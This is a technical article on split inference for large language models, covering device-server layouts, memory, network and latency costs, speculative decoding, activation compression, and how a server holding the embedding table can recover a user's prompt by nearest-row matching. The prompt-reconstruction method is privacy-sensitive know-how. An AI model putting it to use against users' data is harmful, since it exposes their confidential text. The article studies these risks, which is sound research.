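# Split inference for large language models: running the token-embedding layer on the user's device and what the server can still learn

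## How a language model can be divided between a device and a server

Split inference runs one large language model on two machines. The user's phone, laptop or workstation (the device) runs the first part of the model, and a remote machine (the server) runs the rest. They exchange lists of numbers instead of text. In the smallest version, the device runs only the token-embedding layer, a lookup table that replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with a list of numbers. In larger versions, the device also runs some of the layers that process those numbers. Split inference appeals to people who need a model too big for their own hardware but don't want to send medical questions or company documents in plain text. Whether the numbers hide the text depends on which numbers the device sends.

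### One prompt through the model

The models here are decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current text generators. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) uses GPT-2, an early, small model from OpenAI, as its example, with the prompt "It is in the spirit".

First, a fixed program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and its tokenizer turns the phrase into 1026, 318, 287, 262, 4437. Anyone with the tokenizer can turn the numbers back into words, so this step does not keep the text secret.

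The embedding layer then looks up each token in the embedding table, a matrix with one row for every vocabulary entry. It fetches row 1026, row 318 and so on, and stacks them. Luo and colleagues give the length of a row as 1,280 numbers, so the phrase is now a grid of 5 by 1,280. The layer does no arithmetic, and the same token always gets the same row.

The grid then passes through a stack of blocks, each of which outputs a grid of the same shape. The rows of these grids are the model's activations, or hidden states. Each block has an attention part, which adds information from earlier positions to each position, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. Attention in these models never uses later positions, so the third row depends only on the first three tokens.

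After the last block, the model multiplies the last row of the grid by another matrix, the output head, to get one score for each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. A decoding rule then picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random, weighted by the scores. If it picks "of", the program appends "of" to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next token. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

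The second run takes much less computation than the first. Because attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, adding "of" doesn't change the rows for the first five tokens. Inside each block, attention computes two vectors for every position, a key and a value, which are used again when processing later positions. The program saves them in a key-value cache and computes only the new token's row. Engineers call the initial pass over the whole prompt prefill, and the one-token passes that follow decode.

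### What crosses the cut

Write E(x) for the embedding lookup of a token sequence x, B₁ to B_Q for the model's Q blocks, and H for the output head. The whole model is then a chain of functions, each applied to the result of the one before:

scores = H( B_Q( … B₂( B₁( E(x) ) ) … ) )

Nothing requires one machine to compute the whole chain. If the device does the lookup and the first k blocks, the work divides like this:

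device: h_k = B_k( … B₁( E(x) ) … )

server: scores = H( B_Q( … B_{k+1}( h_k ) … ) )

The cut point is where the device stops computing and sends h_k over the network. For a prompt of n tokens, h_k is an n-by-d grid of numbers during prefill and a single row of d numbers at each decode step, where d is the model's row length. Every block keeps the grid's shape, so a designer can put the cut after any of them. When k is zero, the device runs no blocks and sends only the tokens' rows from the embedding table.

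Real systems also send some metadata. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a working system whose messages start with a short header containing the shape of the grid, a flag that separates prompt from generation, and a position in the cache. The server learns the number of tokens in the prompt from the shape alone, but the words and token numbers stay on the device.

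### Four layouts

The minimal layout keeps only the embedding table on the device. *Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses this layout, calling the lookup the "local encoder" and the rest of the model the "cloud encoder". The device adds random noise to the embedding rows before sending them. The server returns one vector representing the input text rather than a written reply, and the device cleans up this vector so the user can feed it into a classifier or other tool. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) also does the lookup on the device, but it compresses the rows there and has the server correct for the noise.

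Ordinary serving software also supports the embedding-only layout, and there it produces written replies. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, has an option that lets a server accept a grid of prompt embeddings in place of text. NVIDIA documents the same feature for its Dynamo software, in which the server skips its embedding layer, then runs the transformer layers and the output head as usual. The server therefore holds the entire model, including its own copy of the embedding table, and generates the response itself. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page nonetheless lists "Privacy-Preserving AI" as the first use, on the ground that sending embeddings lowers the risk of exposing confidential information. Any such protection could apply only to the prompt, because the server has the response in plain tokens.

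A device with more memory and computing power to spare can run the embedding table and the first few blocks. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) treats this as the standard form of split inference, with the device running far fewer blocks than the server. The server runs the remaining blocks and the output head, then chooses the next token. The device must run that token through its own blocks before the server can continue, so every token of the response requires a round trip across the network.

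In the third layout, the device runs the embedding table and the first blocks, the server runs the middle blocks, and the device runs the last blocks and the output head. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RAC*, describe it as a head, a middle and a tail with two cut points. Activations cross the network twice per pass, once in each direction, but the scores, the choice of token and any calls to outside tools stay on the device.

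Cunningham's example is Mistral 7B, an openly downloadable model with 32 blocks that represents each token as a row of 4,096 numbers. The first two and last two blocks run on a local graphics card, and the 28 in between run on a rented one. To generate the next token, the device looks up the newest token, runs it through the first two blocks, and sends the resulting row to the server. The server runs its 28 blocks, using its cache, and sends one row back. The device then runs the last two blocks and the output head, and picks the token.

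*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) spreads a model's blocks over many volunteers' machines so that people without expensive hardware can run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Each volunteer's server holds as many consecutive blocks as its graphics card can fit, and the user's program finds a chain of servers that together cover all the blocks. The program looks up the prompt's rows of the embedding table locally, sends them down the chain, receives the output of the final block, and applies the output head itself. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) puts the user's share at under 3% of BLOOM's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Luo and colleagues draw the Petals client with a few blocks of its own, but both Petals papers give it only the embeddings and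 the output head. Petals is therefore a both-ends-local layout with no local blocks, and the first volunteer in the chain receives exactly what a server would receive if only the embedding layer ran on the user's device.

| Layout | Device runs | Server runs | Where the next token is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | Embedding lookup | All blocks, output head | Server |
| Table and first blocks | Lookup, first few blocks | Remaining blocks, output head | Server |
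| Both ends | Lookup, first and last blocks, output head | Middle blocks | Device |
| Volunteers (Petals) | Lookup, output head | One run of blocks per volunteer | Device |

Each machine stores the key-value cache for the blocks it runs, because moving the keys and values over the network at every step would defeat the purpose of caching them. If the device holds only the embedding table, the server stores the whole cache. If the device also runs a few blocks, it keeps a small cache for those and the server keeps the rest. Cunningham's server holds a separate cache for each session and deletes it after five minutes without activity. A server therefore keeps data derived from every token of the conversation for as long as the session lasts, even though it receives only one new row per step.

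Petals also has to recover lost parts of the cache, because a volunteer can switch off a computer at any moment. The user's program keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage of the chain. When a server disconnects, the program finds a replacement and sends it the stored inputs, from which the replacement rebuilds the lost keys and values. This design was not meant to protect privacy. The 2022 paper states that volunteers who run the first layers can recover the input tokens, and it advises anyone with sensitive data to use only trusted servers or to set up a private network of them.

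### Where the idea came from

Engineers were splitting neural networks between devices and servers before anyone did it for privacy. *Neurosurgeon* (Kang, Hauswald and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheduler that chooses the layer at which a phone hands the computation over to a data centre. The aim was to save time and battery power, because uploading a photo over a mobile connection often took longer than processing it. Across eight vision, speech and language applications, the scheduler made responses 3.1 times faster on average than sending everything to the cloud. In image networks, unlike transformers, the data grows in the early layers and shrinks later, so the scheduler could choose a cut that left far less data to upload.

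Neurosurgeon allowed a single handover, from phone to cloud. *JointDNN* (2018) dropped that restriction and found that the best schedule often ran from the mobile device to the cloud and back, especially during training. This schedule already kept both ends of the network on the device, for efficiency.

Split learning introduced privacy as a reason to divide a network. In *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, Gupta and Raskar (2018) described a data owner, Alice, who cannot share her records, and a computing centre, Bob, who wants to control the network's design and keep part of its parameters. Alice runs her data through the first layers and sends Bob the result with the correct label. Bob finishes the computation, works out how his layers should change, and sends back the correction signal (the gradient) that Alice needs to update hers. Because the two parts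 together compute the same function as the original network, training gives the same result as it would on one machine.

*Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method to hospitals and described several variants. In the U-shaped variant, the data owner runs the network's last layers as well as its first, so the labels stay with the owner. Another variant passes activations along a chain of participants, roughly as Petals later did. The U shape matters more for language than it did for medical scans. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labels used to fine-tune a language model are the input text itself, shifted by one position, so sending the labels to the server also sends it the text.

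Fan and Wang give three reasons for splitting a language model today, all of which come from these lines of work. The device avoids most of the memory use and computation, the user's raw text stays on the device, and the provider can keep most of the weights private, which matters to a company whose model is its main asset.

The third reason is contested. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that proprietary models do not suit this arrangement, because the other parties have to hold some of the weights. This matters less if the provider hands out only an embedding table, or a table and two blocks, which contain little of what makes the model valuable. But the provider then knows exactly what is on the device, which weakens the second reason, because most attacks on split inference start from knowledge of the device's part.

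### The honest-but-curious server

Most research on these attacks assumes an honest-but-curious server, which runs the agreed computation and returns correct results while its operator records the incoming activations and tries to reconstruct the user's text from them. This assumption leaves out active sabotage. Cunningham sets aside servers that return corrupted activations or study the timing of requests, and the Petals paper treats volunteers who return false results as a separate security problem. The passive attacker is a sensible starting point for studying privacy because users have no way to notice someone who only keeps a copy of what arrives.

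The threat models otherwise differ, mainly in which weights the server is assumed to know. Gupta and Raskar's security argument assumed that Bob, who runs the server, did not know the parameters of Alice's layers. They argued that a fully connected layer with N outputs has at least N! equivalent orderings, so with 4,096 outputs and one guess per second, Bob would need longer than the age of the universe to find Alice's parameters. They conceded that Bob could build a decoder if Alice revealed those parameters. If the language model is published, the server can download the parameters of the device's part.

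Fan and Wang therefore assume a white-box attacker, who has every weight in the model, including the embedding table. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* does the same for public models and adds a grey-box case, in which the participants have fine-tuned the model with small add-on matrices. Each participant knows the shared base model and its own matrices, but not the others'. Cunningham assumes the server lacks the embedding table, the output head and the local blocks, but admits that for a public model like Mistral 7B this holds only if the user has privately altered the local part. Few ordinary users would do this. White-box knowledge looks like the realistic default for open models and for any service whose provider supplies the device's software.

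An attacker without the weights may still be able to train on its own examples. In a network like Petals, anyone can be both user and server, so a volunteer can submit known sentences, collect the activations that reach its own server, and learn how the two are related. Luo and colleagues rank three attackers by how freely they can do this. The strongest can make unlimited queries and has sample text of the same kind as the target's prompts. The second can also make unlimited queries, but its text comes from a different source, such as Wikipedia when the target's prompts resemble Reddit posts. The weakest has a limited number of queries and no sample text. In a closed service between one user and one provider, where the device's part of the model is private, it is harder to see how an attacker would get matching pairs of text and activations.

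What the server's operator can observe also depends on where the output head runs. If it runs on the server, the operator receives activations computed from the prompt and can read the response directly. If both ends of the model run on the device, the operator handles two sets of activations, the ones it receives and the ones it returns. Cunningham notes that in the Mistral system both sets are equally close to the text, since the received activations are two blocks after the embedding table and the returned ones are two blocks before the output head. In a Petals chain, a volunteer in the middle is further from both the embedding table and the output head, while the first volunteer receives the embedding rows themselves.

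## What the split costs in memory, computation and network traffic

Llama-3-8B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, is a convenient example. It has 32 blocks and an embedding table with one row of 4,096 numbers for each of its 128,256 vocabulary entries. In the usual 16-bit format, each number takes two bytes and the whole model about 16 GB.

### Memory and computation

The embedding table has 128,256 × 4,096 entries, about 525 million, which take up 1.05 GB. For each token, the device reads one row of 8,192 bytes and does no multiplication. Even a weak processor can do that quickly, so storing the table is the only significant burden.

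Running a transformer block takes far more computation than running the embedding layer. A block has about 218 million weights (436 MB), with about 42 million in its attention part and 176 million in its feed-forward part. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 0.44 billion operations per block. Attention also compares each token with the earlier ones, which adds less than a tenth to the computation for a 4,000-token prompt. The block's key-value cache also takes 4,096 bytes of memory per token, or 16 MB for that prompt.

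| Device runs | Weights held | Operations per token | Share of all operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1.05 GB | 0 | 0% |
| Table and 1 block | 1.49 GB | 0.44 billion | 3% |
| Table and 2 blocks | 1.92 GB | 0.87 billion | 6% |
| Table and 8 blocks | 4.54 GB | 3.5 billion | 23% |
| Table, first 2 and last 2 blocks, output head | 3.85 GB | 2.8 billion | 19% |
| Whole model | 16.1 GB | 15 billion | 100% |

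Moving only the embedding table to the user's device therefore saves the server no arithmetic. It frees at most 1.05 GB of the server's memory, and none in the vLLM and Dynamo version, because the server keeps its own copy of the table. To shift computation onto users' hardware, a provider has to move transformer blocks there.

Phones have little memory for the local part of the model. Guégain and Coignion (2026), in *The Battery Price of edge AI*, ran small open models of 1 to 4 billion weights on a Pixel 8 and an iPhone 14, with the weights compressed to 2, 4 or 6 bits each. The 16-bit versions exceeded the phones' memory budget. One 4-billion-weight model failed to finish on the iPhone at 6 bits per weight, a size of roughly 3 GB. The both-ends layout in the table above needs 3.85 GB, so it would probably fail there too unless the developer compressed the local part.

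### Traffic for the prompt

Token numbers are below 128,256, so each fits in 17 bits and needs 3 bytes. The token's embedding row takes 8,192 bytes, about 2,700 times as much. On a 10 Mbit/s uplink, typical of a modest mobile connection, this difference determines whether the user notices the upload.

| Prompt | Token numbers, 10 Mbit/s | Vectors, 10 Mbit/s | Vectors, 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
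| 100 tokens | 0.0002 s | 0.7 s | 0.07 s |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.01 s | 26 s | 2.6 s |

*Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) does the same calculation for 4,096 tokens and gets about 32 MB, which a 10 Gbit/s link carries in roughly 25 milliseconds. The expansion hardly matters inside a data centre, but it is a problem on home and mobile connections, where split inference would mostly run.

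Running more layers on the device, such as eight transformer blocks after the embedding layer, does not change the size of the upload, because every layer's output has the same size, as *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) also notes.

The layout changes what the server sends back. If the device runs the last blocks, those blocks need keys and values for every position in the prompt, so the server has to return the full grid, which doubles the traffic. If the device runs only the output head, the last row is enough. Returning scores takes much more traffic than returning a row. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which the server computes most of the output head and returns partial scores for the device to complete. With a vocabulary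 of 150,000 and one byte per score, the server sends about 150 KB for every generated token, compared with 4 KB for a row of 4,096 numbers at the same precision. When the user wants only English, the server can drop 70% of the vocabulary, reducing this to about 48 KB.

In a long conversation, the device sends only the rows for new tokens as long as the server still holds the key-value cache. Once the cache expires, which happens after five idle minutes in Cunningham's system, the device has to upload the rows for the whole conversation again. Uploading a cache instead would take even more data, since the cache for all 32 blocks of Llama-3-8B is 131 KB per token, 16 times the size of a row.

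### Why generation waits for the network

After the prompt has been sent, bandwidth matters less. Sending a single row at 10 Mbit/s takes 6.6 milliseconds, while a round trip to a distant server often takes 80 milliseconds.

If the device picks the token, embeds it or runs the first blocks, every token requires a network round trip, because the server can't continue until the device sends the new row. An 80-millisecond round trip limits any such split to 12.5 tokens per second, however fast the two machines are.

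The table-only layout in vLLM avoids the wait, because that server generates the whole response by itself.

### Measurements over a real connection

Cunningham timed the both-ends layout over the public internet. The device was a workstation with an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The server was a rented A100, a data-centre card. The tests covered Mistral 7B and Mistral NeMo 12B, the latter with 40 blocks and rows of 5,120 numbers. For both models, the device ran the first two and last two blocks. It needed 2.0 GB of graphics memory for Mistral 7B and 4.9 GB for Mistral NeMo 12B, whose vocabulary is four times as big.

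| Part of one decode step | Mistral 7B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Network round trip | 77.4 ms | 78.5 ms |
| Device computation | 26.2 ms | 24.4 ms |
| Server computation | 15.9 ms | 21.1 ms |
| Packing and unpacking data | 1.0 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Whole step | 120.2 ms | 124.7 ms |

The parts come from separate averages, so they don't add up exactly. The network accounts for 64% of the smaller model's step time and 63% of the larger one's. This is why the larger model ran almost as fast with 1.7 times as many weights, at 8.0 tokens per second against 8.3.

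In the split, the device's card spends about 26 milliseconds per token on four blocks and the output head. The same card takes just as long to run all 32 blocks of Mistral 7B by itself, at about 39 tokens per second. Most of the device's time in the split must therefore be overhead, perhaps from starting and stopping the card around each network message. Better software could probably remove some of it.

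Two engineering choices affected speed more than the choice of graphics card. The first was how to send activations. The system initially sent each one as encoded text in a separate web request and produced 1.4 tokens per second; switching to binary messages over a connection that stayed open raised that to 7.8. The second was the hosting company. Cunningham rented the same kind of card in Texas from two providers. The one that routed all traffic through proxy machines in Virginia had a round trip of 200 to 400 milliseconds and produced 1.2 tokens per second, while the one with a direct connection had a round trip of 80 to 100 milliseconds and produced at least 11.

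From the timings Cunningham derives a formula for other networks, with times in milliseconds:

tokens per second = 1000 × a / (round-trip time + fixed overhead)

Here a is the average number of tokens gained per round trip, which is 1 in ordinary decoding. The fixed overhead is all the time not spent on the network, 42.9 milliseconds for Mistral 7B. A 20-millisecond round trip would give 1000 / 62.9, or 15.9 tokens per second, and a 150-millisecond round trip would give 5.2. Even with no network delay, the formula gives only about 23 tokens per second, well below the 39 that the card reaches alone.

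These are projections. The formula came within 2.4% of the measured speed for ordinary decoding, but only at the round-trip time where the timings were taken, so nobody has tested it at 20 milliseconds. It also fits one of the paper's own results badly. In interactive sessions with a different server, an RTX 4090, ordinary decoding reached 10.9 tokens per second at a stated round trip of about 80 milliseconds, where the formula predicts 8.1. At 10.9 tokens per second, each step takes 92 milliseconds, which leaves about 12 milliseconds for all the computation. That is less than half of what the device alone needed in the instrumented runs, so those runs seem the safer guide.

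The split made poor use of the hardware for Mistral 7B, because the RTX 3090 can hold the whole model and run it several times faster without sending anything over the network. The split becomes useful when the model doesn't fit on the card. NeMo's 12 billion weights take about 24 GB in 16-bit form, which is all of the card's memory. Cunningham estimates, but did not test, 6 to 7 tokens per second for a 70-billion-weight Llama model and 3 to 5 for the 405-billion-weight version, both with an 80-millisecond round trip. The network's share of each step should shrink as models grow, because the server's computation takes longer while the round trip stays the same. The estimate of 9 GB of device memory for the 70-billion-weight model looks low, because four of its blocks take 6.8 GB in 16-bit form and the embedding table and output head take another 4.2 GB.

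### Getting several tokens from one round trip

If the network delay is fixed, the remaining way to speed up generation is to produce more than one token per round trip. The device can guess the next few tokens and send them together for the server to check in one pass, which takes little more time than processing a single position.

In the simplest form, Jacobi decoding, the device fills a block of upcoming positions with arbitrary guesses and sends all their rows at once. The model predicts a token at every position. The device replaces the wrong guesses with these predictions and repeats until nothing changes. The block rarely settled more than one or two tokens at a time, and over a network the system slowed to about 1.5 tokens per second.

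Lookahead decoding stores short sequences from failed attempts during the repeated passes, because they often appear in the text a little later, and offers them as candidates when they seem to fit. The device accepts candidate tokens up to the first one that differs from the model's top choice. With that rule, the final text should match ordinary decoding exactly, and Cunningham found that it did for both models on four prompts of 200 tokens each.

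With stored sequences of three tokens, the system produced 1.21 tokens per round trip, and Mistral 7B sped up only slightly, from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens per second. Sequences of seven tokens slightly increased the number of accepted tokens but not the speed, because each step had more positions to send and compute. The kind of text affected speed more than sequence length did. With sequences of five tokens, code generation ran 27% faster than ordinary decoding on the 7B model and 30% faster on the 12B model, since code is full of repeated phrases and closing brackets. Conversation ran 6% faster on the smaller model and no faster on the larger. Creative writing on the 12B model ran 9% slower, because the extra positions took more time than the rare correct guesses saved. Cunningham puts the break-even point at 1.15 to 1.20 tokens per step.

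These figures come from two prompts per category, with the model always choosing its highest-scoring token. Chat services usually sample tokens at random, which makes upcoming tokens harder to guess. The paper's faster results, 13 to 17 tokens per second with lookahead, come from the interactive sessions on the RTX 4090 server. That is 33% to 44% of the speed of the fully local model.

A trained draft module guesses more accurately. The small one on the device in Li and colleagues' prototype proposes five tokens at a time, and the server accepts 85% of them. On a device with a graphics card, drafting cut the time per token from 126 to 96 milliseconds. The saving is modest for such a high acceptance rate, probably because the emulated link's round trip took only 20 milliseconds, which left little waiting to remove. The device also sends its draft tokens to the server for checking, which reveals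 the response to the server.

In the same tests on weaker devices, the system took 151 milliseconds per token on a laptop-class processor without a graphics card and 164 on an embedded ARM board, compared with 215 and 224 for a plain split without drafting or the other optimisations. Li and colleagues also report that their system beats a cloud-only service, but that service took about 240 milliseconds per token even with no round trip per token. Cunningham's server ran 28 blocks of a similar model in 16 milliseconds, so the comparison among split designs is more informative than the one with the cloud.

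### Compressing the activations

Drafting saves round trips and does nothing for the 26-second prompt upload. For that, the device has to send fewer bytes.

The obvious method is quantisation, which rounds each 16-bit number to one of a few levels. A signed 4-bit code can cover the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The sender divides the largest absolute value in the grid by 7 to get the step size, then sends each number as a whole number of steps. This works badly for transformer activations because a few of their values are far larger than the rest. If the largest absolute value is 100, the step is about 14, and every number with an absolute value below 7 rounds to zero.

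Those few large values can't simply be cut off either. Sung, Palakonda and colleagues (2025), in *Memory- and Latency-Constrained Inference of Large Language Models via Adaptive Split Computing*, found that only about 0.0005% of the activation values in Llama-2 13B exceeded 100, but altering only those values changed the model's accuracy substantially. Their system sends the large values exactly, as a short list with positions, and quantises the rest, choosing the number of bits separately for each token. At 3 bits, Llama-2 7B still scored 69.2% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 55.3% using Atom, a general-purpose quantisation method. Part of that lead comes from the split, because their server keeps its layers at full precision, while Atom rounds throughout the model.

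RAC, the system by Yang and colleagues, takes the idea further. If both machines already hold a grid that resembles the new one, the sender can transmit only the differences between the two grids. These differences are smaller and more even than the original values, so four bits describe them more accurately.

RAC depends on finding a good reference for each message, and the reference varies by situation. For a prompt sent to the server, RAC searches earlier requests for identical stretches of tokens. It often finds long matches because software agents repeat the same instructions and tool descriptions in every request. For the prompt's activations coming back, the reference is the grid that the device has just sent. During decoding, a small one-block transformer on each side predicts the next row from the previous ones. Each direction has its own predictor, and the first decode step is sent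 uncompressed because there is nothing yet to predict from.

A reference R usually needs adjusting before use. RAC divides each row into groups of numbers and finds, for each group, the scale α and shift β that bring αR + β closest to the new activations H. The sender then rounds the difference

E = H − (αR + β)

and transmits it with α, β and the step size. The receiver computes αR + β and adds the rounded difference. The sender performs the same reconstruction, errors included, so that both machines have identical references for the next message. For prompts, RAC can also send the largest differences at 16-bit precision.

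The activation values then take up 27.8% of their original size for the prompt and 25.0% during decoding. These percentages exclude scales, positions and other metadata, so the real saving is somewhat smaller. Yang and colleagues did not test Llama-3-8B, but if the same ratio held, its 4,000-token upload at 10 Mbit/s would take a little over 7 seconds instead of 26.

The models lost little accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems scored with lenient answer matching, and MATH-500, a harder set.

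| Model and test | Uncompressed | Plain 8-bit | Plain 4-bit | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B, GSM8K | 80.6 | 80.9 | 1.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3 30B, GSM8K | 86.1 | 84.4 | 0.7 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, GSM8K | 91.9 | 80.4 | 1.9 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, MATH-500 | 65.8 | 48.0 | 0.8 | 65.4 |

The plain 4-bit column is a weak baseline because it uses a single step size for the whole grid. Removing RAC's decode predictors lowered the GLM model's GSM8K score from 80.2% to 69.8%, but Qwen lost only one point and Llama less than a fifth of a point. On the larger models, much of RAC's benefit may come from ordinary quantisation in small groups.

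The speedup depended on the speed of the link. Yang and colleagues ran eight requests at a time over an emulated network, with 100 Mbit/s for prompts and 10, 5 or 1 Mbit/s for decoding. The average wait for the first token fell by a factor of 1.24 to 2.72, and the average time per later token fell by a factor of 1.01 to 2.79, with larger decoding gains on slower links. Some cases got worse, such as Qwen at 5 Mbit/s, where the median wait for the first token rose by 12 milliseconds. In a separate sweep of 25 bandwidth combinations, RAC shortened the time per token in 18. Sending uncompressed data was faster in several of the high-bandwidth combinations, where compressing can take longer than sending.

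RAC also asks the server to store activations from earlier requests, since the search for matching text needs them. That is awkward in a system meant to limit what the server holds, and Yang and colleagues state that compression alone does not guarantee confidentiality. (Some designs compress and add privacy noise in the same step, which is a different aim.)

*FourierCompress* (Ma, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt's grid as an image. A Fourier transform rewrites it as a sum of smooth and rapidly varying patterns, and the device sends only the smooth ones. Cutting after the first block, this shrank the activations 7.6-fold on average and lost less than 0.3% accuracy across ten sets of reasoning questions. The method failed at deeper cuts. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, the accuracy of a 1-billion-weight Llama model fell from 74.6% with a cut after block 1 to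 48% after block 15, no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues saw a related decline. As the device ran more blocks, the similarity between activations for repeated text dropped from about 0.95 to between 0.70 and 0.38, depending on the model. The compressed size therefore probably varies with the depth of the cut, even though the uncompressed size doesn't.

Lossless compression reduces traffic without affecting the model's accuracy. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) describes a system called BloomBee that separates the exponent bits of each 16-bit number from the remaining bits, because the exponents repeat more often, and then compresses both with a standard compressor. In its tests, one LLaMA-13B workload moved 76.5 MiB of activations and spent 28 seconds on communication at 20 Mbit/s. If the device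 holds only the embedding table, the ideal lossless compression is to replace each unaltered row with its 3-byte token number.

### Where to cut

A cut in the middle of the model is rarely the best choice for speed alone. The traffic is the same wherever the cut falls, and each block takes a fixed time on either machine, so moving one more block to the device either always saves time or always adds time. When the server is faster, the fastest split puts as little as possible on the device, although running the whole model there can still be faster because it eliminates the traffic.

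Whether the split processes a prompt faster than running the whole model on the device depends on the speeds of the device and the link. A device that sustains 1 trillion operations per second needs about 56 seconds to run a 4,000-token prompt through the 32 blocks of Llama-3-8B. Uploading the embedding rows at 10 Mbit/s takes 26 seconds, so the split is faster. A device ten times faster needs only 5.6 seconds, which makes running the blocks locally faster. Both times grow in proportion to prompt length, so a longer prompt hardly changes which option is faster. For very short prompts, the network round trip matters more than either time.

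The balance is different during generation, because the device has to read every weight it uses for each new token. At a memory bandwidth of 50 GB per second, which is plausible for a phone, the 16-bit model takes 300 milliseconds per token, assuming it fits in memory. With 4-bit weights it takes 75 milliseconds, about as long as a round trip to a distant server.

Tests on small devices are consistent with this. In *Splitwise*, Younesi, Najafabadi Samani and colleagues (2025) trained a program to place parts of a model on a device or a server as conditions changed, using a Galaxy S23 phone, a Jetson board and a Raspberry Pi 5 on emulated networks. The program kept most of the computation on the device at 10 Mbit/s and moved much more to the server at 100 Mbit/s. It could place individual attention heads, the parallel units inside a block's attention part, so it did not divide the model at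 a single point, and its divisions were not meant to protect the prompt. Over wireless links, however, the overhead of sending large activations often cancels the time saved by splitting, according to *WISP* (2026).

In tests by Younesi and colleagues, the battery of a phone handling 600 requests an hour lasted longest, 3.4 hours, when the phone sent everything to the cloud. Guégain and Coignion found that generating text entirely on phones used about three times as much energy per token as a server that processed 100 prompts together. But a server that handled one prompt at a time used 5.4 times as much as the shared server, which was more than the phones used. A split server could become similarly inefficient if it spends its time waiting for one user. Cunningham's A100 computed for only 16 of every 120 milliseconds, and it would need other users' requests to use the idle time.

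Designers split the model in the middle because of other limits. Sung and colleagues start with the device's memory. Their method lists every combination of cut point and numerical precision, then discards those that reduce accuracy by more than 1% or would overflow the memory once the key-value cache reaches its full length. It picks the remaining combination that keeps the activations most precise. If a slow link then makes the system exceed the time limit, the system compresses more heavily or generates fewer tokens.

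The other reason to put blocks on the device is privacy, and how much this slows generation varies widely with the hardware. Cunningham estimates that each extra block adds 3 milliseconds on the RTX 3090, so going from four local blocks to ten would slow generation by 10% to 15%. A phone with 50 GB per second of memory bandwidth would need about 9 milliseconds just to read each extra block's weights, which take up 436 MB.

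## What the server learns when only the embedding layer is local

A device that runs only the embedding layer avoids that delay. But a token always gets the same row of the embedding table, whatever the words around it, so anyone with a copy of the table can turn the rows back into the exact text.

### Matching rows to tokens

The server would be unable to tell two tokens apart only if they had the same row in the embedding table. Each row starts training with different random numbers, so the rows of commonly used tokens stay distinct. Tokens that almost never occurred in the training text can end up with nearly identical rows, but they also rarely appear in prompts.

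To decode a prompt, the server compares each vector it receives with every row of the table and picks the closest. Write h_j for the vector at position j, e_v for the row of token v, and V for the number of vocabulary entries. The server's guess for position j is

x̂_j = the v in {1, …, V} that minimises ‖h_j − e_v‖

where ‖h_j − e_v‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. Mai and colleagues use this formula to test how well noise hides the rows. Fan, Wang and colleagues use the same search, comparing angles instead of distances, as the last step of an attack on deeper cuts. When the device sends unaltered rows, the smallest distance is zero and the guess is right.

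Take a vocabulary of four tokens with rows of two numbers each. The device sends (0.8, 0.6).

| Token | Row in the table | Distance from (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.63 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.89 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 1.90 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

The server identifies token 4. It also learns the word order, because the rows arrive in the order of the text. If the device sends (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (1, 0), the prompt was tokens 1, 4, 1. With a real model, the server then uses the tokenizer to turn the tokens back into the prompt, including its capitals, spaces and typing errors.

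GPT-2 adds a position vector to each row before the first block, so if the device does this step, the same word produces different vectors at different places in the prompt. But the position vectors are part of the model's weights, and a server that has them can subtract each one from the row at the same position. Llama models apply position information inside the attention part of each block, so the device sends the rows unchanged.

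Decoding takes little compute. The search takes one comparison per vocabulary entry, which for Llama-3-8B means 128,256 comparisons of 4,096 numbers, or about 1 billion operations per token. Running that token through the whole model takes 15 billion, so the search would add about 7% to the server's work. If the rows are unaltered, the server can instead index the table once and then find each row in a single step.

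Small errors don't protect the text either. If rounding or compression turns (0.8, 0.6) into (0.7, 0.7), the vector is 0.14 away from token 4's row and 0.76 from the next closest. In a real table, some tokens are easier to confuse than others. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes an attack on deeper GPT-2 activations that also ends with a nearest-row search. The attack got 542 tokens wrong across 450 prompts, and 417 of those began a new word. The most frequent failures were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Many common words have rows that point in almost the same direction, so a tiny error can select the wrong one. A randomly generated password may therefore be easier to recover than ordinary prose. The errors in prose also offer little protection, since a reader can usually guess a missing "the".

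### Why the server usually has the table

The server normally has the embedding table because the provider supplied it or the model is public. The vLLM and Dynamo servers also need a copy to embed the tokens they generate.

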